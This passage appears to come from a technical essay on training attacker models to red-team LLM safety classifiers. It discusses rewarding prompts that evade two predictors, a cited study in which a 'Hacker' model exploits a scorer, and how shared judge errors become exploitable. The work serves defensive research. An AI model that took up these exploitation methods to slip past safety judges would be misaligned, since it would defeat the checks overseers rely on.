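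A different reward could target failures that both predictors miss. The attacker would receive it when both predictors classify a prompt as safe but a judge labels the response harmful. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a related signal to find a scorer's mistakes. Its attacker, called the Hacker, receives the highest reward for answers that the scorer rates highly and that a second model doesn't flag as exploiting the scorer.

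For a red team, though, most of this reward would at first come from the judge's errors. In the invented pool, a judge that wrongly flags 3% of safe responses would again give about 30 false rewards for each real one. Requiring two judges to agree would reduce this to about one false reward per real one, if their errors were independent and they caught every failure. But guards share some of their errors. If both judges wrongly flagged the same 0.3% of safe responses, there would be about three false rewards for each real one, and the attacker would learn to exploit these shared errors. At least one judge, preferably a person, must therefore check the results without contributing to the reward.
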